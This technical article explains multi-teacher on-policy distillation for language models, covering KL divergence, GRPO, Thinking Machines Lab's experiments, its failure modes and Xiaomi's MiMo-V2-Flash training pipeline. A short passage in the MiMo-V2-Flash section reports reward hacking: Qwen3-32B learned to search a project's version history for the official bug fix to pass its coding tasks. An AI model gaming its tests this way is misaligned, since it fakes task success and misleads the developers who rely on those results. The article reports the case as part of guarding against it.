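# Multi-teacher distillation: training one model from several specialised teachers

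## Distillation, reinforcement learning and the problem of combining skills

Multi-teacher distillation trains one language model to take over the skills of several specialised ones. A developer starts from a common model and trains separate copies of it to be specialists, for example in mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions. The developer then freezes the specialists and uses them as teachers for a single student, the model that people will use. In the most common version, the student writes its own answers and the specialist in the relevant subject scores every token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation in *MOPD*, and Xiaomi used it to build its model MiMo-V2-Flash. Lambert (2025) now lists it among the standard training recipes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps revising.

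The method joins two older techniques, distillation and reinforcement learning. Developers turned to it because training a model in one skill can damage another.

### Next-token probabilities, fine-tuning and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, a model halfway through a proof, with a vocabulary of only "so", "hence" and "banana", might compute logits of 4.09, 3.66 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, so each token affects the ones that follow.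 The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, and Lambert divides this stage into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a ready-made answer and adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more probable. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the example's token. In the proof above, the loss would be 0.51 if the example continued with "so" and 4.6 if it continued with "banana". Preference tuning uses human judgements of which answer is better, and mostly shapes style.

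In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, the model attempts a problem itself instead of learning from ready-made answers. A program then checks the result, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running the model's code against tests. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the single score for the whole rollout is called an outcome reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the successful rollouts more likely.

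Much of this work relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers each question several times (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, including any false step in a correct answer. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the second network, about as large as the model, that earlier algorithms trained to estimate the expected reward. It also limits how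 far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

Methods for checking a model's output differ a good deal between domains. Mathematics needs a comparison of final answers, and software engineering needs a sandbox to run code. Instruction following and creative writing, as Ma and colleagues describe, usually need a grader with a rubric. Each domain's training pipeline reliably produces a model that is good at that domain.

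### Distillation and the two directions of KL divergence

Distillation trains a student on another model's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An example text contains only the token its author wrote, whereas a teacher's distribution also ranks the alternatives. Hinton and colleagues argued that this ranking holds much of what a model has learned about how to generalise. An image classifier gives a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. To give such small probabilities more influence on training, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a "temperature" above 1 before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "banana" in the proof rises from 0.01 to about 0.07.

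A small network made 146 errors on a test of handwritten digits, but only 74 when it also learned to match the softened outputs of a large network, which itself made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, which they tuned on the test set, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like for the student to recognise one.

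Matching a teacher requires a measure of how far the student's distribution Q lies from the teacher's distribution P. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions:

forward KL = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

reverse KL = Σ Q(v) · ln( Q(v) / P(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Both quantities are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability for it, while reverse KL uses the student's probability. Here are two students that each miss the teacher's distribution in a different way.

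| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| "hence" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| "banana" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL from teacher | | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Reverse KL from teacher | | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Student A is the closer match by forward KL, even though it would write "banana" three times out of ten. Forward KL gives that token little weight because the teacher hardly ever produces it. In reverse KL, "banana" alone adds 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01) = 1.02 to A's total. Student B has almost dropped "hence", which is a good continuation. This omission adds 0.89 to B's forward KL but nothing to its reverse KL, which counts only the excess probability on "so". A student that minimises reverse KL therefore concentrates on tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, and may lose some of the teacher's variety.

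In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL in language models because a small student cannot reproduce everything a large teacher might write, and forward KL pushes it to spread probability over text that the teacher would almost never produce. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) also found that reverse KL improved quality but reduced variety, though the best choice of divergence depended on the task. The contrast may also matter less than the table suggests. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which both directions reach the same optimum after enough training, so they differ mainly early on. The argument from limited capacity is also weaker when the student and teachers are copies of one model, as in the pipeline of Ma and colleagues.

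A second reason for using reverse KL does hold in that setting. Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that reverse KL is an average over what the student would write, so it can be estimated from text sampled from the student.

### Whose text the student learns from

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. For a language model, the policy is its next-token distribution. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as a human, a teacher or an earlier version of the model. GRPO is on-policy, or very nearly, while supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is off-policy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reserves a separate term, "offline",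 for learning from a fixed collection of text.

The difference matters because a model builds on its own output. Helwig, in *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, part of the documentation of the training library verl, gives the example of a teacher that prefers geometric proofs and a student that tends towards algebraic ones. Off-policy distillation trains the student to continue geometric proofs. When the student works alone, it begins an algebraic proof and reaches steps for which it had no guidance. Mistakes cause the same problem, because a competent teacher rarely drops a minus sign and so its answers contain few examples of how to continue after dropping one. Researchers call this mismatch between the training text and the student's own output exposure bias.

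Robotics researchers worked out how badly a learner's errors can compound well before today's language models existed. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter. If errors did not compound, the learner would make about εT mistakes over T steps. In the worst case it makes on the order of εT², because one mistake leads to situations absent from the demonstrations, where further mistakes are likely. With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, that means up to ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound. Longer tasks leave more room for compounding, and a reasoning model's answer can run to thousands of tokens.

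Their remedy was DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first copies the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled examples to the dataset, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the cycle. Under suitable assumptions, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². One assumption is that the expert can recover from the learner's errors within a few steps. If it can't, the guarantee weakens. The same problem affects language models. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead a student once the text so far contains an error.

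On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on the text it tends to write at every token, whereas an outcome reward gives one number for the whole attempt.

### From specialist classifiers to language models

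Hinton and colleagues trained specialists from a common ancestor in the same 2015 paper that introduced the term "distillation". Their baseline model had trained for about six months on an internal Google collection of 100 million images in 15,000 categories. They copied its weights into 61 specialists and trained each on a group of 300 categories that the baseline tended to confuse, such as types of bridge. The specialists trained independently of one another, in days instead of weeks, and raised accuracy from 25.0 to 26.1 per cent, but they had to run alongside the baseline model. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged at the end of the paper that they had not yet shown how to distil the specialists' knowledge back into the single large network.

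Later that year, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at Google DeepMind did something similar with game-playing agents. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), they trained a separate agent on each of three Atari games and then trained one student on the outputs of all three. The student averaged 116.9 per cent of its teachers' scores, while an agent of the same size that learned the three games jointly by reinforcement learning reached 83.5 per cent. With ten games, a larger student averaged 89.3 per cent, but its results varied widely, with 155 per cent on Seaquest and 32 per cent on Space Invaders. In preliminary trials, joint training on ten games reached only chance level on most of them, so the team offered no comparison. They blamed interference between the policies, rewards on different scales and the instability of the learning algorithm. The task was easier than a language model's in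 one respect, because the student had a separate output layer for each game and was always told which game it was playing. The student learned only from situations in its teachers' play, so the training was off-policy.

On-policy distillation reached language models in 2023. Agarwal and colleagues trained students of 77 million to 800 million parameters on their own outputs, with a teacher of about 3 billion. On summarisation, this improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did, and the figures for translation and arithmetic were 1.7 and 1.9. Gu and colleagues applied reverse KL and reinforcement learning tools to models of up to 13 billion parameters. Small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, because the teacher gave it high probability, and similar problems were familiar from reinforcement learning. The objective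 also favoured short answers, even empty ones. The team addressed these problems by drawing part of the training text from the teacher and correcting for length. Both groups used one teacher at a time, mainly to make a smaller model out of a larger one.

### When training one skill damages another

All of a model's skills depend on the same weights, so an update that improves its mathematics can weaken its other skills. *DeepSeekMath* reports a severe case that occurred before any reinforcement learning. A model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens of code, solved 40.0 per cent of the problems in the MBPP programming test. After training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it solved 17.0 per cent. When DeepSeek mixed the code and mathematics from the start, the model solved 39.4 per cent.

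Reinforcement learning tends to cause smaller losses, but several groups have found them. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone raised its mathematics average from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered chat from 37.9 to 37.0 and instruction following from 28.7 to 27.6. When the model was trained on instruction following, chat and mathematics in turn, its instruction-following score was 38.6 after the first stage and 36.7 at the end, a loss of about a fifth of what that stage had gained. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a second effect besides forgetting, called rigidity, in which a model already trained on one domain may gain less from training on the next. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw", in which one skill improves as another declines.

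Some of the damage is easy to undo. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and then returned briefly to mathematics. The mathematics score rose from 57.66 to 66.04. This quick recovery suggests that the later stages had disturbed the skill more than erased it. The study also found that the conflict between domains came from small sets of weights on computation routes that several domains share. Across the whole network, the updates for different domains pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which on its own would suggest little conflict.

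*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, and found that the skills interfered little and helped one another a good deal. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 42.68 to 58.46, while training on science raised it to 53.79. One joint run performed about as well as training separate specialists and merging them, and used 58.3 per cent of the computing time. The choice of domains may explain part of the disagreement with other studies, since three of these five consist of reasoning problems with checkable answers and none is open-ended chat. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because *One Step, One Lead* (2026), which also used Qwen3-4B, found that joint training on four domains fell clearly short of separate training in mathematics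 as well as in chat and instruction following, and by a smaller margin in code. How much training on one skill harms another seems to depend on the mixture, the starting model and the details of the run, and most of this evidence comes from models of about 4 billion parameters.

### Other ways of combining skills

The most direct alternative is mixed reinforcement learning, in which the developer pools the prompts from all domains and trains one model on them in a single run, scoring each answer with the reward for its domain. Nothing needs merging afterwards, but the domains can interfere with each other during training. Ma and colleagues found that the joint model performed somewhat worse than the separate specialists.

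Sequential reinforcement learning, which Ma and colleagues call cascade RL, trains a model on one domain at a time, with each stage starting from the model produced by the last. Each stage can have its own settings, but the stages cannot run in parallel, and earlier skills may decay while later ones improve. The instruction-following scores in *CARE-RL* fell in this way.

A developer can also train specialists separately, have them write many answers, and fine-tune the student on those. This is the simplest form of multi-teacher distillation, and the specialists can train in parallel. But the student's training is off-policy, so it gets no guidance on the situations its own mistakes create.

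Weight averaging requires no further training. The developer takes specialists with the same architecture and sets each weight of the new model to the mean of the corresponding weights in the specialists. A variant called task arithmetic uses the checkpoint from which all the specialists were trained. It subtracts the checkpoint's weights from those of each specialist, scales the differences and adds them back to the checkpoint. The results vary considerably with how the weights are combined, because training may have moved the same weight in opposite directions in two specialists.

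Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses separately trained specialists, so each domain can have the reward and settings that suit it. The student trains on text it writes itself, and a routing rule, often just a label on the prompt, determines which teacher scores each answer. Song and Zheng point out that good specialists do not automatically produce a student that retains all their strengths.

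## Thinking Machines' experiment: feedback on every token against one reward per answer

A teacher that scores every token should train a student faster than a reward given once per answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured how much faster, using one teacher and one student at a time. The company compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is who won, and on-policy distillation to playing with an analysis engine that grades each move.

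### The teacher signal

The derivation starts from the reverse KL of a whole answer. With Q for the student and P for the teacher as before, and y for an answer of T tokens that the student has written,

reverse KL = average over y of [ ln Q(y) − ln P(y) ]

Token probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the bracket splits into a sum with one term for each position. Reversing the sign of that term gives the teacher signal:

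a_t = ln P(y_t | text so far) − ln Q(y_t | text so far)

The reverse KL is minus the average of a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T. Thinking Machines Lab uses a_t as the reward for token t. A positive signal makes the token more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The student has already computed its own probabilities while writing, and the teacher needs only one pass over the text to compute the others. Training can even use unfinished answers. (The company scores only the token the student wrote, though DeepSeek-V4's developers compare whole distributions.)

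Suppose a student works out 8 − 2 × 3 from left to right and writes "First subtract 2 from 8 to get 6, then multiply by 3 to get 18". The correct answer is 2. If one of four attempts at the problem succeeded, GRPO gives every token in this failed attempt an advantage of −0.58. The teacher's signal differs from token to token, as these invented probabilities show.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Teacher signal | GRPO score |
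|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | −0.58 |
| "subtract" | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 | −0.58 |
| "6" | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.58 |
| "18" | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 | −0.58 |

The penalty falls on "subtract", where ln(0.02/0.60) = −3.40. The wrong result, 18, gets no penalty because it follows from what the student had already written. Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer.

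Most of the feedback in the table falls on a single token, and feedback on real answers is also very uneven. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, calculated how strongly each token pulls on the student's logits. The total pull is 2 × |a_t| × (1 − Q(y_t)), which comes to 2.72 for "subtract", 0.59 for "First" and 0.001 for "18". They distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics. In the trained student's answers, the 5 per cent of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 54.1 per cent of the pull, and the top 10 per cent for 74.6 per cent.

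The signal is also negative on average. At any position, its mean over the student's possible choices is minus the reverse KL, and the reverse KL is never negative. Training still works because the probabilities have to sum to one, so a token with a small penalty can become more likely when other tokens get larger ones.

### Credit for later gaps

Rewarding each token with its own a_t is a simplification. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, compare it with the exact gradient of the reverse KL. Let g_t be the gradient of ln Q(y_t), the direction that makes token t more probable. To lower the reverse KL, the weights should move along the average, over the student's answers, of

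(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T) × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of positions. Pairs in which the signal comes before the token average to zero. The earlier signal is already settled when the student draws the token, and g_t on its own averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. That leaves

exact update: sum over t of (a_t + a_(t+1) + … + a_T) × g_t

token-level update: sum over t of a_t × g_t

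The exact update credits each token with its own gap and all later gaps, because an early token affects what the student writes later. The token-level update drops the later gaps, which makes it biased.

For example, suppose student and teacher both open a proof with algebra half the time and geometry half the time, so the signal for the opening is zero. After a geometric opening, the student takes a false step with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, while the teacher has the reverse probabilities. The signal at that step averages −1.76. The exact update also counts this against the opening and makes geometry less likely, while the token-level update only corrects the step. If the student can learn the right step, the token-level update is enough, because a student that matches the teacher at every position also matches it over whole answers. If the student is too small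 to learn the step, the token-level update still doesn't make geometry less likely, so the student keeps starting proofs it can't finish.

Dropping the later gaps lowers variance, because those gaps depend on thousands of random choices, many of them unrelated to the token in question. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case variance of the token-level update grows with the square of the answer's length, compared with the fourth power for the version that multiplies the two full sums. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16. These are upper limits, and the variance in a real run may be far lower.

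Thinking Machines Lab ran a toy experiment in multi-teacher distillation. One teacher moves a point along a line to a target on the left, another to a target on the right, and a student network of about 4,000 parameters learns both tasks. A discount factor sets how much weight later gaps between student and teacher get, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight). At 0, the student learned to move towards both targets with all three random seeds. At 1, it often settled in the wrong place, and in several runs the variance at 0.75 or 1 stayed at least ten times higher than at smaller values. The lab also tried discount factors above zero on language models, saw no improvement and kept the token-level update.

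### Counting bits

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the teacher's advantage to the amount of information it provides. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a reward carries 0.08 bits on average. The essay *bits per sample* adds that the model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward. A teacher scores each of the answer's N tokens, so the information can grow in proportion to N.

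Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* had already tested one consequence of this argument. If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small number of trainable weights should be able to hold them. LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter, with about 3 million weights, did as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument, but it shows only that the changes reinforcement learning makes can be compact.

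The count for distillation is also an upper limit. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the gap between teacher and student was small on most tokens, so a 5,000-token answer contains far fewer than 5,000 useful corrections.

A more basic problem with counting bits is that they can be irrelevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is hard to explain by the bit count. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers provides a loss at every token but works less well than reinforcement learning. The essay's explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in next-token prediction concern other features of the text.

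The essay's reasoning also applies to distillation from a teacher, though the essay doesn't discuss it. The teacher's feedback reflects every difference between the two models. If the teacher is a copy of the student that has had reinforcement learning in mathematics, most of the differences should come from that training. An unrelated teacher may also differ in phrasing, format and length, and the student gets feedback on those too.

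### What the company measured

In the first experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without post-training, and fine-tuned it on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model. The fine-tuned model scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model, which worked slightly better as a teacher than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The company still calculated the compute as if it had used the 32-billion-parameter model.

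The headline saving of 9 to 30 times compares distillation with further fine-tuning, which the company did not run. It estimated from the trend in its earlier results that reaching 70 per cent by fine-tuning would take about 2 million prompts. Training the student on these would take another 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, about 9 times the 1.7 × 10²⁰ for distillation, including the teacher's scoring. If the developer also has to generate the teacher's answers for fine-tuning, the ratio is 30. In GPU hours, the ratio of 9 becomes about 18, because scoring finished text runs efficiently in parallel.

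For reinforcement learning, the company relied on figures from the Qwen team, which had used a similar model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Starting from that model, the team reached 67.6 per cent with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4 per cent with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

A second experiment compared the two methods more directly. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computing overall, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. The company's explanation is that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for good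 strategies, while the student only has to learn the final strategy and not those the teacher tried on the way.

These savings exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The figures for teacher compute cover only generating and scoring text. In the second experiment, the teacher came from the reinforcement learning run, so anyone starting from the base model would have to do that run before distillation. The 50-to-100-fold saving applies only when a teacher already exists. A developer who trains specialists for several domains must do all that reinforcement learning first, and dense feedback reduces the compute needed for the later step of putting their skills into one student.

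The company also repeated the mathematics experiment with a single prompt, a calculus problem about a limit. The student wrote 256 answers to it in each of 20 steps, 5,120 in all, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. Repeated reinforcement learning on one problem often leads a model to memorise the final answer, but in distillation the student writes different text in each attempt and the teacher scores all of it. One limit problem contains very little of the mathematics in AIME, so the student had probably picked up general habits of reasoning that the base model was already capable of.

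The last experiment dealt with forgetting. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. It measured knowledge with its own questions, and instruction following with IF-eval, a public test.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| after training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| after training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
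| the 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the final step, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher, on general chat prompts unrelated to the company. The student recovered most of its lost ability to follow instructions, and its knowledge score also rose. Adding more chat data to the fine-tuning never brought instruction following back to its original level. Even fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers made it worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that this may happen because every finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model slightly and the errors build up. In distillation the teacher stays fixed, and its feedback pulls the student back when it drifts.

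### When the teacher rewards bad answers

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to what the student does. The claim holds for a student that matches the teacher exactly, since it can be no worse than the teacher. During training, however, the teacher scores text that it might never write, and its probabilities for such text may be a poor guide to quality.

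The clearest case is repetition, which Gu and colleagues had already seen in small students. Once a student has written the same sentence several times, any good text predictor will give another repeat a high probability. If the student gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.80 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the signal is +0.17 and training reinforces the loop. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher kept giving high probability to repeated tokens in such loops, including loops of the word "wait". They also found penalties unrelated to reasoning. Their student and teacher split some special markers into different tokens, so the teacher penalised text it would have written in another form. Ignoring those markers raised the student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 40.7.

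Cui, Yan and colleagues compared a successful run with a failed one in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In the successful run, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, close to the teacher's 39.3, and its answers became shorter.

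In the failed run, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, but 99.4 per cent of its answers hit the length limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1 per cent hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run, so it could not be used to detect the failure.

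The cause was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues collected answers from each untrained student and ranked them by average teacher signal. With JustRL, the highest-ranking answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, they were long, repetitive and almost never correct. These answers were rare at first, but training made them common. Qwen3 teachers with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters produced a similar failure, so using a stronger teacher did not prevent the problem.

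The two runs also differed in their students, training problems and length limits, so the comparison doesn't show that the teacher alone caused the difference in results. Follow-up runs with the same Qwen3-4B teacher suggest that the match between teacher and student matters a great deal. When the team excluded answers that hit the length limit, the student recovered from the collapse, and its average on four competition tests rose from 10.16 to 13.24. When they started from a student that had already been fine-tuned, the collapse never happened and the average was 16.38. That student rarely wrote the long, repetitive answers, so the teacher signal had little to amplify. Thinking Machines Lab's results fit this explanation, since its students had either been fine-tuned or learned from a teacher with the same starting point.

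*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which first reported the failed pairing, gives two conditions for success. The teacher and student need compatible patterns of reasoning, and the teacher must have capabilities the student did not encounter in its own training. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that it matters how closely related the teacher and student are. They gave DeepSeek students of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters either a same-sized teacher trained with reinforcement learning or a larger DeepSeek model. The larger teachers scored higher on benchmarks, but the students learned little from them. The larger teachers tended to differ most from the student on technical details such as digits, while the biggest differences with same-sized teachers were more often at the start of sentences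 and where the reasoning changed direction.

Hong and colleagues also explain how answers can get worse while agreement with the teacher improves. An update at one position changes the student's predictions everywhere else, because they all depend on the same weights. The update may lead the student to start lines of reasoning it can't complete, and the next round of feedback then applies to that worse text.

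Even successful distillation may not enable a student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each AIME problem and found that the trained students' advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. They then took the problems that only a trained student had solved, sampled the original student up to 1,024 times on each and checked the reasoning by hand. No problem remained that only a trained student could solve. The distilled students had become more reliable on problems the original student could already solve with enough attempts, which is a real gain for a user who asks once. The evidence comes from 1.5-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics, and larger models might behave differently.

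### Filtering answers by their outcome

One reply is to check the teacher against the outcome reward. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) average the teacher signal over each answer. They keep a correct answer if the average is zero or positive, and a wrong one if it is zero or negative. They leave all other answers out of the update and give the usual feedback on every token of the answers they keep. The attempt at 8 − 2 × 3 would be kept, because it is wrong and its four listed signals average −0.70.

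The filter raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.68 to 45.88 for the 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.34 to 49.43 for the 8-billion-parameter one. On three programming benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter student improved from 55.04 to 58.97. The filter added only about 2 per cent to the training time because it reuses the answers and teacher probabilities that distillation already needs.

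The gains are clear, but the claim that they come from removing misleading guidance is less convincing. In the run with the larger student, the filter discarded 48.63 per cent of answers. The average signal was negative for 94.25 per cent of all answers, so wrong answers with a positive signal can account for at most 6 of those 49 percentage points. The rest must be correct answers with a negative average, which is normal for text the student has sampled from its own distribution and need not mean that the teacher was steering the student away from the solution. When Gan and colleagues trained a student only on the kinds of answer the filter rejects, it still scored 43.41, barely below the 44.34 of ordinary distillation, so those answers evidently contained plenty of useful feedback.

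The filter also requires a way to check whether an answer is right, so it can't be used for most open-ended chat. Xiaomi's alternative in MiMo-V2-Flash, which adds an outcome reward to the teacher signal, has the same requirement.

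## MiMo-V2-Flash: specialists trained separately, then merged

The language models in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments each learned from one teacher at a time. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used several teachers to train MiMo-V2-Flash, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* named the method in January 2026. MiMo-V2-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, so it uses only about 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters for each token. (These subnetworks are called "experts", but they are unrelated to the specialist teachers.) Other developers soon adopted the method, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it.

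### The three stages

Xiaomi first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent tasks (those in which a model uses tools over many steps). Xiaomi's own specialised checkpoints wrote the answers, so this stage was already a form of off-policy distillation. It produced a strong general model, which scored 89.3 on AIME 2025 before any on-policy distillation.

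In the next stage, Xiaomi trained separate specialists for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning. Programs and a language-model judge checked answers in mathematics and code, while a judge with a rubric graded helpfulness and safety. The coding agent trained on about 120,000 tasks, most of them real problems reported on GitHub. It read and edited files and ran commands inside a container, and unit tests determined the reward. Xiaomi found that this training also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks.

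Xiaomi also had to guard against cheating, because some task environments still contained the official bug fix in the project's version history. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B increasingly searched for this fix. Xiaomi repaired its environments and checked that its own model did not do the same. If a specialist had learned to search for the fix, it would have given high probability to the commands for doing so in the student's rollouts, and distillation would have reinforced them.

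The last stage is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student answers prompts from all domains, and the domain label on each prompt determines which specialist scores the answer. Ma and colleagues run the specialists as separate services, which score each answer as soon as it is complete. Scoring adds almost no time because it happens while the student is still writing other answers.

Only one teacher scores each answer, so two teachers never give conflicting feedback on the same token. Training in different domains can still conflict, because all domains share the student's weights. A teacher can also be a frozen copy of the student. Its feedback is zero at first, but if training in other domains changes the student's behaviour, the feedback pulls the student back towards the copy's behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab used the original Qwen3-8B in much the same way to restore instruction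 following.

### The loss

Write P for the specialist that the prompt's label selects, Q for the student and T for the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is

loss = − average over answers of (1/T) × [ w_1 A_1 ln Q(y_1) + … + w_T A_T ln Q(y_T) ]

A_t = ln P(y_t) − ln Q(y_t) + α × (outcome score)

The first part of A_t is the teacher signal from the previous section. Training treats w_t and A_t as constants, so the gradient acts only through ln Q(y_t). Dividing by T gives every answer the same weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer.

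The importance weight w_t corrects for a technical mismatch. One program (SGLang) writes the rollouts and another (Megatron-LM) computes the updates. Even with identical model weights, rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly, and in a mixture-of-experts model it can send a token to a different subnetwork, which changes the result more. The weight is

w_t = probability of the token in the training program / probability in the writing program

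If the training program's version of the student gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the version that generated the rollouts gives it 0.50, the token's weight is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The token should count for less because it appears in the rollouts more often than the training program's version would produce it.

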